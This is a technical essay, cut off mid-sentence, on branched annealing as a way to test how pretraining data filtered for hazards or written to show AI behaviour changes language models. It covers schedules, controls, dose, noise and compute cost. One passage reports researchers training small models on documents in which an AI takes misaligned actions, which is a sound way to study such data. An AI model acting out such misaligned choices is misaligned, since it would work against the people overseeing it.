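# Branched annealing runs as controlled experiments on safety data

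## The annealing phase and the kinds of safety data tested in it

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a large language model. A training program feeds the model text from web pages, books, code and scientific papers, and the model predicts each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After every batch, the program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not yet learned to answer as an assistant. Developers teach it to do so in post-training, where they fine-tune it on sample conversations and then usually apply reinforcement learning or a related method to favour the answers they want.

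A base model gets most of its knowledge, and perhaps some of its later behavior, from the text it was trained on. Safety researchers would therefore like to know the effects of particular kinds of text. For example, they want to know how much less a model knows about dangerous viruses if the developer leaves out papers on them, and whether the finished assistant behaves better if the developer adds stories in which AI systems behave well. The direct way to find out is to pretrain one model with the text and another without it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with several models of 6.9 billion parameters (weights), each trained on 550 billion tokens, under a compute contract of $476,000. Those models are small, and nobody can afford to repeat the pretraining of a commercial-sized model for every question about data.

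Branched annealing avoids the expense by changing only the end of the run. The anneal, also called the cooldown or decay phase, is the last, short part of pretraining, in which the learning rate falls towards zero and the developer usually switches to a better mix of data. The learning rate is the size of the step by which training changes the weights. In *YuLan-Mini*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) trained a model of 2.4 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of warmup, 990 billion at a constant learning rate and 80 billion of anneal, about 7% of the total. An experimenter who saves a checkpoint just before the anneal can rerun the anneal many times with different text, without repeating the trillion tokens of training before it.

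A checkpoint here is a stored copy of the weights and the optimizer state, which is the record of recent updates needed to resume training as if it had never stopped. When several anneals start from the same checkpoint, that checkpoint is their branch point. If the experimenter varies only the training text between them, any difference between the finished models comes from the text or from chance.

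### Learning-rate schedules

The learning-rate schedule takes training from large early steps, which make fast progress, to small final steps, which let the weights settle. For years nearly everyone used the cosine schedule, in which the rate rises to its peak during a brief warmup and then falls along half a cosine wave over the rest of the run, typically to a tenth of the peak.

How steeply the learning rate falls depends on the length of the run, so the developer has to fix the length in advance. The Chinchilla project, a 2022 study of how best to use a given amount of compute to train language models, found that a cosine run reaches its lowest loss (a measure of prediction error) only if the learning rate stops falling when training ends. *MiniCPM* (2024), a report on a family of small language models, repeated the test with a tiny model of 36 million parameters. At each of four run lengths,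 the cosine schedule that matched the length gave the lowest loss.

Cosine schedules are awkward to branch from. At a checkpoint from the middle of a run, the learning rate has already partly decayed, yet the model looks worse than one from a run planned to stop there. At a checkpoint from the end, the learning rate is too low for much further progress. The developer can raise it again, but Hägele and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, warn that this causes loss spikes from which training recovers slowly.

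MiniCPM's answer was the warmup-stable-decay schedule, or WSD. (Hägele and colleagues trace the shape to a "trapezoidal" schedule in a 2022 paper by Zhai and colleagues, so MiniCPM supplied the name more than the idea.) Take a run of N steps, with W steps of warmup and D steps of decay. At step n the learning rate is:

- the peak rate times n/W, up to step W;
- the peak rate itself, from step W to step N − D;
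- the peak rate times a factor that falls from 1 to 0, over the last D steps.

The long middle part of the schedule is the stable phase. During the decay, the factor that multiplies the peak learning rate can fall linearly, but Hägele and colleagues got consistently lower loss with the curve 1 − √x, where x is the fraction of the decay completed. A quarter of the way through the decay, the learning rate is at three quarters of its peak with the linear schedule and at half with this curve.

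The loss falls slowly during the stable phase, then drops sharply once the decay starts, ending about where a cosine run of the same length would have. With a model of 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, Hägele and colleagues measured an average benchmark score of 46.26 for cosine and 46.23 for a constant rate followed by the 1 − √x decay. A developer therefore loses almost no performance by using WSD for the real run. This matters because branched anneals take little extra compute only if the long run was going to be trained anyway.

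The required length of the decay is less settled. *MiniCPM* found that for its 36-million-parameter model, a decay over 10% of the tokens was sufficient and one over 2.5% was too short. Hägele and colleagues saw the gains flatten at around 20% of the steps, although in a longer run 5% nearly matched cosine. *IMU-1* (2026), a report on training small models with little data, matched cosine with a 20% decay but got a worse loss from a 10% decay than from no decay. The 10% result is hard to reconcile with the curves from other work and may well be noise. The length matters for experiments on data because if the decay is too short, the model doesn't finish settling in any branch, and one data mix may then beat another only because the model settles on it faster.

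The schedule is useful for branching because nothing in the stable phase depends on where the run will end. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) describes a main branch that could in principle continue forever at a constant learning rate. A developer can split off from it at any budget and lower the rate quickly to get a strong model. *MiniCPM* used this to study run length. For each of six model sizes, the team took six checkpoints from the stable phase and gave each its own decay, instead of training 36 models from scratch.

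Developers still do this. In *LLM-jp-4*, an October 2026 report on an open family of Japanese models, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues chose WSD because their final token budget might change and they wanted comparable checkpoints along the way. They forked the stable run of their 8-billion-parameter model three times and decayed the learning rate to zero only on the forks, while the main run continued. The forks ended at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens, and the last became the finished checkpoint for that phase of pretraining.

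A developer can use those three forks to see how far training has progressed. To learn about data instead, the experimenter keeps the branch point fixed and varies the text. In an early case, *MiniCPM* took one stable-phase checkpoint of a 2.4-billion-parameter model and annealed it twice, once on ordinary pretraining text and once with high-quality text and instruction data mixed in. It then fine-tuned both models on 4 billion tokens. The comparison cannot separate the effects of the high-quality text and the instruction data because they were added together, but later work on safety data borrows the design.

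### Strict and loose branching

In the strict form of the experiment, all the anneals start from the same stable-phase checkpoint, with the learning rate at its peak and the optimizer state intact. Each branch then decays the learning rate, as the long run would have done next, and the branches differ only in their data. The MiniCPM pair fits this description.

Many experiments are looser. When Meta's engineers used anneals to judge data for Llama 3, they started from an 8-billion-parameter model halfway through its training. The Llama 3 recipe used a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate to roughly half its peak by the midpoint.

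The safety studies with 6.9-billion-parameter models branched even later, after the pretraining stage had finished. O'Brien and colleagues trained on 500 billion tokens with a cosine schedule that lowered the learning rate to a minimum of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. They then "refreshed" the rate and trained on another 50 billion tokens, lowering it to zero. Their configuration lists a single peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴ for both stages, so the rate presumably jumped about 25-fold between them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, started from that project's unfiltered checkpoint and also raised the rate again. At the same point, they lengthened the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens.

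The looseness matters little for comparing branches. Every branch gets the same jump in learning rate and the same longer window, so neither can explain on its own why one branch ends up different from another. But the results may not carry over to an ordinary anneal. Hägele and colleagues note from work on continual learning that raising the rate again can make a model forget earlier material, and a model in that condition might take up new text more readily than one that is simply cooling down. If so, a loose experiment overstates the effect the same text would have in an ordinary anneal. Running both forms on the same safety data would test this.

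Data comparisons can also branch from a shared checkpoint without annealing. Before the second phase of their pretraining, Liu and colleagues continued training from a single checkpoint at 3.8 trillion tokens on eight different mixes, for about 210 billion tokens each. They describe this as continued pretraining and mention no decay. As in a branched anneal, all the runs start from the same model, but the resulting models are unfinished, and concluding that the best mix would still be the best after a decay requires an extra assumption.

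Papers use the word "midtraining" inconsistently, which makes them harder to follow. In the narrower sense, it means a separate late stage of training on selected data, often with the learning rate raised again before it comes down. Liu and colleagues ran a stage like this after the learning rate had already decayed in pretraining, using a further 1.2 trillion tokens that included a large collection of instructions and responses. But many papers use the word for the anneal. O'Brien and colleagues call their 50-billion-token stage an annealing phase and note that it is also commonly called "midtraining". Tice and colleagues started from the same checkpoint and trained for the same number of tokens, but they call the stage midtraining.

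Other papers use "midtraining" more broadly. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) define alignment midtraining as training a pretrained base model on pretraining-style documents whose content bears on alignment, generally before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They start from base models released by other developers, including two of Google's Gemma 3 models, and train a control on the same number of tokens of unrelated text. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) applies the term to training Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The runs in such experiments share a starting point and can have good controls, but they differ from branched anneals because the original developer had finished pretraining before the experiment began.

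### Kinds of safety data

The simplest change is to remove hazardous text, in the hope that the model never learns what it contains. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents on dual-use biology (research that can serve both medicine and weapons). They flagged documents using a list of 6,178 suspicious terms and, in some versions, used a classifier to recheck each flagged document. The experimenter wants to measure which questions the model can no longer answer and whether it has also lost any harmless biology knowledge.

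A developer can also keep the dangerous subject and change what the text teaches about it. A forum post with instructions for hurting someone might become a post about why the instructions are dangerous, or a request for them might appear together with a refusal. This takes more work than deletion because the new text has to be written, in practice by another language model. The model being trained still learns about the subject, which may help it recognise and refuse harmful requests. A harsher variant teaches the model false information. O'Brien and colleagues trained one of their filtered models on synthetic documents about biology containing mistakes designed to look plausible to non-experts.

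Documents about how AI systems behave are a different kind of safety data, because they need not contain dangerous facts. The hypothesis is that a base model learns from its training data what an AI assistant is like, and draws on that by default when it is later asked to be one. Tice and colleagues generated research papers, news articles, science fiction and other documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts as its developers would wish. In one set of models, they added about 500 million tokens of these documents, and only during the last 50 billion tokens. These experiments aim to measure behavior, but a base model has little behavior of its own to examine, so the experimenter has to prompt it to play an assistant or post-train it first. Post-training may weaken or hide the effect.

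Finally, researchers sometimes deliberately add harmful text to the training data of small models that nobody will deploy, to measure how much damage it can do. Tice and colleagues did this with reversed versions of their own documents, in which the AI takes the misaligned action. Adding harmful text also provides a check on other experiments. If a team removes some hazardous text and sees no change, either the text had no effect or the experiment was too weak to detect it. Training a branch on a large amount of the same text helps to tell which.

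## Setting up the branches: arms, cost and noise

A branched annealing experiment consists of arms. Each arm is one anneal from the branch point, or several repeats of it, and the arms differ only in the text they train on. Let θ be the branch point, D₀ the unchanged data mix, D₁ the changed one, and m whatever the experimenter measures on the finished models, such as accuracy on a virology test. The anneal effect at θ is

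E[m | θ, D₁] − E[m | θ, D₀]

where E is the average over everything that chance decides after the branch, mainly the order of the documents.

A developer deciding what to put in a pretraining corpus usually wants to know something else, the full-run effect. This is the difference the same change makes when it applies from the first step of training:

E[m | D₁ throughout] − E[m | D₀ throughout]

This expression has no θ because each run starts from fresh weights and passes through its own checkpoints. Suppose a model has trained on 500 billion tokens that include papers on dangerous viruses. An anneal without the papers shows the effect of removing them partway through training, while a filtered full run shows the effect of leaving them out from the start. These effects can differ, so even a very precise measurement of the anneal effect can be a wrong estimate of the full-run effect.

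### Choosing and restoring the checkpoint

The branch point is normally late in the stable phase, with about as many tokens left as a real anneal would use. An early checkpoint may be too weak to show any effect. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each. The models averaged 25.86% on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, where guessing gives 25%. If an experimenter removed all the biology data from such a model's anneal and its score didn't change, the result wouldn't show whether the data mattered.

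The experimenter also needs to know what data the checkpoint was trained on. A public model with undisclosed training data is a poor starting point for a removal experiment, because the experimenter can't tell how much of the removed text was already in that data.

The training program then loads the weights, the optimizer state, and the positions in the learning-rate schedule and in the data. Most of the runs discussed here use a version of Adam, an optimizer that scales each update using two running averages, one of recent gradients (the computed directions of improvement) and one of their squares. If the program loads only the weights, both averages start empty and the first updates may be badly scaled. With the settings of O'Brien and colleagues, half the weight in the first average falls on the last 7 steps, and half the weight in the second falls on the last 14, so the disturbance should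 pass quickly in an anneal of 11,921 steps. With a slower setting of 0.999 for the second average, half its weight falls on about the last 700 steps.

The main danger is a fault that affects only one arm. For example, an experimenter might save money by using the completed original run as the control and starting the other arms from saved weights alone. The arms would then differ in their optimizer state as well as their data. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), a study of placing a document's web address before its text, avoided this in the last 10% of its runs by resuming at the same point in the learning-rate schedule with the whole optimizer state. In the experiments on its main web corpus, this stage also used text the model had not seen before. This matters because if the control rereads old text while the treated arm gets new text, the novelty alone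 may favor the treatment.

### Keeping the rest of the anneal the same

Every arm needs the same decay shape, length, batch size and optimizer settings. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (Dremov, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) measured how much these settings affect the result when the data stays the same. The researchers trained a model of 210 million parameters on 2.7 billion tokens, then annealed it repeatedly from the same checkpoint. Changing how much weight Adam's two running averages give to older gradients moved the final prediction error about as much as changing the decay shape did. The worst decay shape, with more weight on older gradients, did about as well as the best shape with the usual settings. They judged the effect of batch size to be relatively minor. If an experimenter tunes the anneal for the new data mix but leaves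 the control on its old settings, the tuning alone could produce a difference of this size.

Ideally, every arm also trains on the same sequence of documents, except in the slots where the data differ, so that each shared document is used at the same learning rate in every arm. Tice and colleagues mention reshuffled data as a possible reason why some of their models' capability scores changed.

Using the same data order in every arm probably won't make the random differences between arms cancel. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) cites earlier findings that a small instability is enough to cause most of the variation in a network's final loss. Two arms that differ in only a few documents may therefore end up differing almost as much as two arms with different orders. Sharing the order takes no extra compute, but repeat runs are still needed.

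### The control arm and the dose

The control arm runs the full anneal on the unchanged mix. The checkpoint can't serve as the control because the loss drops during any learning rate decay, and we would wrongly attribute that drop to the new data.

According to the log *#934 Phoenix Cooldown Mix Ablation*, Marin, an open project to train language models, had run many cooldown experiments without carefully controlling for the effect of changing the data mix mid-run. In the new experiment, one arm keeps the original mix of web text and code to show the effect of the learning-rate decay by itself. A second arm switches to Nvidia's Nemotron web data and code, a third adds a collection called Dolmino to that, and a fourth adds the rest of the candidate data. Comparing each arm with the one before it shows roughly what the new data adds.

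One comparison by Tice and colleagues has a gap of this kind. They trained some models on a billion extra tokens after the anneal, half of them synthetic documents about AI and half replayed from the anneal. The baseline model stopped before this stage, so it missed both the extra tokens and another rise and fall of the learning rate. A second baseline trained on a billion replayed tokens would have closed the gap with little extra compute. The comparison between models given documents about well-behaved AI and those given documents about misbehaving AI doesn't have this gap, because both were trained on the extra billion tokens.

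When the treatment is synthetic text, a second control is often worth adding. Documents written by a language model share a style, and training on many of them may change a model whatever their subject. An arm trained on the same amount of text from the same generator, but about an unrelated subject, separates this effect from the effect of the subject. Baines, Bostock and colleagues trained their controls on unrelated text for a similar reason.

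The experimenter then sets the dose, which is the number or share of anneal tokens that come from the data under test. Tice and colleagues used about 500 million tokens in an anneal of 50 billion, or 1%. In an anneal of 5 billion tokens, 1% is only 50 million, and nobody knows in advance whether the share or the number determines the effect. It is best to state both, along with the number of distinct tokens, because ten passes over 50 million tokens are a different treatment from one pass over 500 million.

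A single dose that has no effect may have been too small, and if it does have an effect, a tenth of it might have been enough. Testing several doses, including one far above anything a developer would use, helps with both problems. In a removal experiment, an arm with extra hazardous text serves as the extreme dose.

### The replacement rule

Removing documents leaves a branch short of its token budget. If the experimenter trains only on what is left, the anneal is shorter and the learning rate falls faster, which breaks the rule that branches must be equal in length. The experimenter therefore has to make up the missing tokens with other data, chosen according to the replacement rule.

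The removal arm trains on D₀ − H + R, where H is the hazardous text and R is the text that replaces it. The difference between this arm and the control measures the effect of training on R instead of H, not the effect of removing H without replacing it.

O'Brien and colleagues trained all their models on the same number of tokens. Where they rechecked flagged documents with a classifier, they replaced the removed documents with ones that the word list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of scientific text similar. Tice and colleagues instead drew replacements at random from the text they had kept. Their filtered anneal had 46.6 billion distinct tokens, some of which were repeated to reach 50 billion.

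The same filter can lead to different conclusions depending on what text replaces the tokens it removes. Suppose a filter removes 2 billion tokens of virology and the model's score on a general biology exam falls by two points. If ordinary web text filled the gap, the model may have done worse simply because it read less biology overall. If harmless biology filled it, the drop is better evidence that the filter removed something the exam needs. On a test of hazardous knowledge, though, harmless biology can make the removal look less effective than web text would, because it teaches related facts that help with some of the questions. I don't think either replacement is neutral, and running both requires only one extra arm.

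Additions raise the same question in reverse, since other text may have to be cut. Tice and colleagues list their 500 million synthetic tokens on top of the 50 billion, which lengthens the anneal by about 1%, too little to matter. At a dose of 20%, the extra length would matter, and the experimenter would have to shrink the other sources, preferably all in proportion. Tice and colleagues' mix also includes a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to teach the models the test format. Cutting those questions to make room would change scores on a multiple-choice safety test for reasons unrelated to safety.

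### Evaluating the arms

All arms need the same test questions, prompts and scoring, and the same post-training if the experimenter wants to measure assistants. Small models are sensitive to wording and to the order of the answer options, so Tice and colleagues asked each question in eight versions (four phrasings, each with both orders of the two options) and averaged the results.

The choice of test can decide whether an effect is visible. *Comparison of eval metrics for OLMoE data ablations*, a log from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), compares two data mixes on a model of 1 billion parameters. The better mix raised the average on nine core tasks from 47.6 to 49. The developers of that mix had reported a rise from about 26 to 30 on a different set of tests. The comparison is rough, because the second pair of scores was read off a published table and the training lengths differed. Still,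 a team relying on the nine tasks might have dismissed a useful change of data. The log leaves out the multiple-choice version of MMLU as "basically noise".

When there are many tests, one will usually make the new data look better by chance. The Marin team named its measures in advance: loss on a broad collection of text, loss on instruction data, and MMLU accuracy. A safety experiment would name at least one test of the hazard or behavior in question and one test of the abilities that should stay intact.

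### What it costs

Let S be the number of tokens in the stable phase, A the number in one anneal, and k the number of arms. Branching takes S + kA tokens of training. Training every arm from scratch takes k(S + A).

Suppose the shared run is S = 500 billion tokens, each arm's anneal is A = 50 billion, and there are six arms. In a removal experiment, these might be the unchanged mix, one with half the hazardous text removed, one with all of it replaced by harmless biology, one with all of it replaced by web text, and two with extra hazardous text. Branching takes 800 billion tokens, while separate runs take 3,300 billion. If the checkpoint already exists, branching needs only 300 billion, one eleventh as many as separate runs. Tice and colleagues were in this position because they reused a checkpoint from O'Brien and colleagues.

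Tice and colleagues estimate that one full run of their 6.9-billion-parameter model, including post-training, takes about 20,000 hours on H100 processors (Nvidia chips for data centers). At their assumed $1.75 per hour, that is $35,000. The anneal has one eleventh of the pretraining tokens, so its proportional share is about 1,800 hours, or $3,200. This figure is rough because the anneal's longer context window makes each token more expensive, while the total also includes post-training.

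O'Brien and colleagues kept the window constant and needed 15,632 hours for the same number of tokens, or about 1,400 per anneal. Most of the gap between the two totals may come from hardware efficiency, since each of their processors ran 558 trillion operations per second, compared with 449 trillion for Tice and colleagues.

Some of the compute an experiment needs doesn't shrink when the training is shorter. O'Brien and colleagues put the compute for building their filter and applying it to the anneal data at 0.61% of a full run. The same amount is nearly 7% of a single anneal. The experimenter does most of this work only once, however many arms use the filter.

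### Run-to-run noise

Two anneals on the same text in different orders end with different scores. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a report on fine-tuning, describes a project that compared recipes without checking how much one recipe's scores varied between runs. The team then repeated an unchanged recipe with new seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices. On a test of 1,000 questions, the usual error bar was ±3.4 percentage points, which covers only the chance involved in which questions the test contains. The variation from training was about twice as large. The team concluded that it had been reporting differences too small for its measurements to resolve.

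Let σ be the standard deviation of the score between repeats of the same arm, and r the number of seeds per arm. The average of an arm has variance σ²/r, so the difference between two arms has variance 2σ²/r and standard deviation σ√(2/r). To detect a true difference δ with 80% probability, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, δ has to be about 2.8 of these standard deviations (1.96 for the 5% level plus 0.84 for the 80% power). Solving for r gives

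r ≈ 16σ²/δ²

A difference as large as σ therefore takes 16 seeds per arm, and a difference of 3σ takes 2.

The formula assumes that the experimenter already knows σ. Two seeds per arm estimate it poorly, so a standard t-test would detect a difference of 3σ only about 39% of the time. Three seeds per arm raise this to about 78%. Alternatively, the experimenter can assume that all arms are equally noisy and pool their repeats to estimate σ. With six arms run twice each, the test then detects the difference about 71% of the time.

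Few measurements of σ exist for anneals. The most direct comes from *Metadata Conditioning*, which continued training a 1.6-billion-parameter model from its 90% checkpoint three times, each time on different text from the same source. The standard deviation was 0.1 to 0.9 points on individual tests and 0.1 points on the average of ten tests. Madaan and colleagues report figures for full runs, using ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial weights. The table applies the formula to some of these values, rounding up.

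| Test | Runs compared | σ (points) | Seeds per arm to detect 1 point | Seeds per arm to detect 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten tests | 3 anneals, 1.6B | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 3 anneals, 1.6B | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| HellaSwag | 10 full runs, 7B | 0.21 | 1 | 1 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 3 anneals, 1.6B | 0.4 | 3 | 1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10 full runs, 7B | 0.80 | 11 | 2 |
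| CommonsenseQA | 3 anneals, 1.6B | 0.9 | 13 | 2 |
| HumanEval (164 coding problems) | 10 full runs, 7B | 1.11 | 20 | 3 |
| COPA (100 questions on cause and effect) | 10 full runs, 7B | 2.15 | 74 | 9 |

Of the two tests that appear twice, one shows less noise in anneals and the other shows more, although we would expect less because anneals have less time to drift apart. The models also differ in size, and three runs give only a very rough estimate of σ. Under the usual assumptions, the true value could be anywhere from half to about six times the estimate.

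There is also some evidence that data order alone can produce nearly all the usual variation in loss, at least over a whole run, and data order still varies after a branch. *Pre-training under infinite compute* trained small, 300-million-parameter models from scratch, five for each source of randomness. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Dremov and colleagues annealed one checkpoint on reordered data and found that decay shapes that kept the learning rate high for longer left the finished models further apart.

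Comparing successive checkpoints of a single run takes less compute than repeating the run, and it also gives a measure of noise. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models with ten different initial weights and ten different data orders. The more a test's score varied across these repeats, the more it also varied between the last checkpoints of one run (R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order). Checkpoint noise therefore helps with choosing a test before the experiment starts. It is a riskier way to estimate σ for an anneal, because the learning rate is almost zero near the end and successive checkpoints barely differ, even if a second anneal would have produced a different result.

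Smoother measures can reduce the number of seeds needed. Instead of counting right answers, the experimenter can record the probability the model gives to each right answer. Madaan and colleagues found that this raised the ratio of the mean score to its standard deviation from 46 to 382 on ARC-Challenge. But the ratio also rose from 52 to 348 on MMLU, where the models were guessing, so a score may be steady only because it doesn't respond to anything. Heineman and colleagues divide the spread of scores between different models by the noise, which is a better guide to whether a test can tell two data mixes apart. They also recommend measures such as perplexity, a form of prediction error, over accuracy on the basis of this ratio.

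The largest gap in the noise estimates is for the safety measures. Tice and colleagues trained each model once because of the cost, and their error bars show how much one trained model's results vary across the eight prompt versions, not how much a second anneal would have changed them. The main differences in behavior they report are tens of points, far larger than any σ in the table. The losses of 2 to 4 points they report on general abilities are harder to distinguish from noise.

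Repeats use more tokens, but the total is often manageable. With six arms, three seeds each and an existing checkpoint, the experiment takes 900 billion tokens, less than two full runs. Extra seeds are most valuable in the control arm because every comparison uses it. With five treated arms, the best split gives the control a little over twice as many seeds as each of the others. If the five comparisons are independent and each is tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 23%, so any arm with a surprising result is worth rerunning.

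### One checkpoint or several

Starting every arm from the same checkpoint removes a large source of variation. Some pretraining runs turn out better than others because of lucky initial weights or a lucky order of early data. This luck differs between arms trained in separate full runs, but branched arms all share it, so it cancels when the experimenter subtracts one arm's results from another's.

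Differences in how checkpoints respond to the data do not cancel out. One checkpoint may already have learned most of the virology in H, so removing H from its anneal changes little, while another may still be learning it. Running more seeds from the first checkpoint will make the estimate for that checkpoint more precise but give no information about the second.

Suppose the anneal effect varies between checkpoints with standard deviation τ. With c independent checkpoints and r seeds per arm at each, the estimate of the average effect has variance

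τ²/c + 2σ²/(cr)

Extra seeds shrink only the second term. If τ and σ are both one point, 16 seeds per arm from a single checkpoint give a standard error of 1.06 points. Spreading the same number of anneals over four checkpoints, with four seeds per arm at each, reduces it to 0.61 points.

An experiment with several branch points needs the least compute when they all come from one stable run. An experimenter could save checkpoints at 300, 400 and 500 billion tokens and run two arms with two seeds at each. That makes 12 anneals, or 1,100 billion tokens including the stable phase. The forks that Liu and colleagues made from their Japanese model would suit this design if each fork had a second arm with different data. With this design, the experimenter can test whether the effect grows or fades as the model trains on more data before the branch. But the three checkpoints share their initial weights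 and early data, so the experimenter can't measure how much the effect varies between stable runs.

That requires separate stable runs with different seeds, which brings the total to cS + ckrA training tokens. Three runs with the same 12 anneals take 2,100 billion tokens. Showing that two checkpoints respond differently also takes more seeds than showing that one responds at all. The comparison involves four noisy averages instead of two, so detecting a difference of a given size takes about 32σ²/δ² seeds per arm at each checkpoint, twice the earlier number. A team with limited compute could do this part with small models, whose stable runs need less of it, and use the resulting τ as a rough guide to how far to trust a single checkpoint of a larger model.

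## How the learning-rate decay weights the data it sees

A paper on virology can have a large effect on the finished model or almost none, depending on when the model trains on it. The difference can be extreme within an anneal, because the learning rate falls from its peak to zero. Two experiments with the same dose of the same documents can therefore produce different results if one anneal is longer, starts at a higher learning rate or includes the documents at a different point.

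### The final weights as a weighted sum

Most large language models train with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The strength of this shrinking is the weight decay, λ. Let θ_t be the weights after step t, η_t the learning rate and u_t the direction that Adam computes from its running averages. Then

θ_t = (1 − η_tλ) θ_{t−1} − η_t u_t

Applying this rule repeatedly, from the branch point θ_0 to the last step T of the anneal, gives

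θ_T = θ_0 ∏_{j=1…T} (1 − η_jλ) − Σ_t [ η_t ∏_{j>t} (1 − η_jλ) ] u_t

The final weights are a weighted sum of the branch-point weights and all the updates since. In each update's coefficient, shown in square brackets, the learning rate η_t sets the update's initial size, and the product is the fraction that remains after later steps shrink it. Coefficients are small for old updates, which many steps have shrunk, and for the last updates, where η_t is close to zero.

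*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) describes how multiplying each bracket by λ turns the sum into a weighted average. The coefficients, including the one for the branch-point weights, then add up to 1, so we can read them as shares.

Suppose the peak learning rate is 3 × 10⁻⁴, the weight decay λ is 0.1, and the learning rate falls linearly to zero over 12,500 steps of 4 million tokens each, or 50 billion tokens. The rate averages half its peak, so the learning rates sum to 1.875. Multiplying by λ gives 0.19, so the branch-point weights keep a coefficient of about exp(−0.19) = 0.83, and the anneal's updates make up the other 0.17. If the stable phase before it was 500 billion tokens at the peak rate, the anneal has 9% of the tokens and 17% of the total coefficient, roughly twice as much per token as the stable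 phase.

The first half of the anneal's steps accounts for 73% of that 17%, and the last tenth accounts for 1%. The coefficient is highest at the branch point and falls from there, so an update halfway through the anneal counts about as much as one made 74 billion tokens before the anneal began. By this measure, text in the second half of the anneal counts for less than ordinary web text from the end of the stable phase.

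The coefficients don't measure knowledge, so 0.83 does not mean that the annealed model retains 83% of the facts it could recall at the branch point. Each update combines millions of tokens, and its direction depends on all the training before it, so removing one document also changes the later updates. Later text can repeat a document's content or overwrite what the model learned from it. A model trained with λ set to zero can still forget, even though none of its updates ever shrink.

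### Training re-evaluation curves

Bergsma and colleagues wanted to see which parts of the training data a finished model has retained. They take the final weights, go back through the training batches in their original order, and compute the loss on each one. The result is the training re-evaluation curve:

L_re(t) = L(B_t; θ_T)

where B_t is the batch from step t. Since the batches all come from the same mix, the curve would be flat if the model had retained them equally. In practice it is high for early batches, which the model predicts about as well as text it has never seen, and it dips somewhere later in training.

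The re-evaluation curve differs from the usual training loss, which records how well the model predicted each batch at the time. The two can move in opposite directions. In one test with 610-million-parameter models, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training. The re-evaluation curve then rose because the model was retaining little of the new text, even though the training loss fell quickly.

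To test whether the dip marks the best place for valuable data, Bergsma and colleagues trained ten models on 50 billion tokens each. Each model was trained on the same 5 billion tokens of a code-rich mix, but in a different tenth of the run. The model that got them where the curve was lowest ended with the best loss on held-out code. The same held for two other schedules, and in each case the best position also beat spreading the code evenly. With a linear decay to zero, the lowest point came near the end of training but before the last steps.

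Measuring a curve requires a finished run, so the researchers looked for a way to predict it. They found that its shape depends mainly on the learning-rate schedule and on the timescale τ = 1/(ηλT), the fraction of a run of T steps over which AdamW effectively averages its updates. Changing the learning rate, the weight decay or the batch size moved the dip in the same way whenever it changed τ by the same amount. Their formula for the curve, scaled so that forgotten text scores 1, is

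1 − c(x)^0.5 · x^m

where x is the fraction of training completed, c(x) is the AdamW coefficient at that point, and m is an exponent they fit to small models. The factor x^m allows for the fact that an early update may no longer help once the rest of the weights have moved on. With m fitted on models of 111 million parameters, the predicted and measured shapes had a correlation of about 0.98 for models of up to 3.3 billion.

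The factor makes the dip later than it would be from the coefficients alone. In the worked example, if the run includes the 500 billion tokens of the stable phase, the lowest point is at the branch point for any m below about 3, but halfway through the anneal for m = 10. The fitted exponent changes with the schedule and the number of tokens per parameter, so an experimenter can't simply reuse one from another run.

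In the test closest to an anneal, Bergsma and colleagues started from a 3.9-billion-parameter model that had trained on 900 billion tokens and whose learning rate had already decayed to zero. They raised the rate again and trained on 18 billion more tokens, decaying it linearly to zero. They inserted 1.3 billion tokens of text with extra mathematics either halfway through this stretch or at the very end. Inserting it halfway gave a lower loss on held-out mathematical text than inserting it at the end, at all three peak learning rates they tried. At the highest rate, though, even the halfway placement left the model worse than before the extra training.

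The evidence from this test is weak because the differences were small, there were only two positions, and three wins out of three would happen by luck one time in eight. But the result agrees with the larger sweep of ten positions, and the test's setup resembles the loose branching in the safety studies of O'Brien and Tice.

It also goes against the common practice of saving the best data for last. *Straight to Zero* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, warned that this may be a mistake when the learning rate decays linearly to zero, because the finished model had its lowest loss on batches slightly before the end. When the rate stayed constant or fell only to a tenth of its peak, models fitted the very last data most strongly. Dremov and colleagues saw the same contrast before and after a WSD anneal. The model at the branch point fitted recent text most strongly, while the annealed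 models best fitted text from somewhat before the end, and how far before depended on the decay shape. Bergsma and colleagues also use the predicted curve to explain why Llama 3 405B gained nothing on a mathematics test from an anneal of about three steps.

### The river valley

The coefficients describe the size of the updates but don't explain why the loss drops so sharply once the decay begins. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* offers an explanation based on the loss landscape, the surface formed by the loss at every possible setting of the weights. It compares this landscape to a deep valley with steep sides and a river running gently downhill along the bottom. At a high learning rate, noise from the random choice of batches bounces the model between the hillsides as it moves downstream. When the rate falls, the model settles towards the river, and the loss drops to reflect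 progress that the bouncing had hidden.

Under simplifying assumptions, including a straight river and plain gradient descent in place of AdamW, the expected loss splits into two parts:

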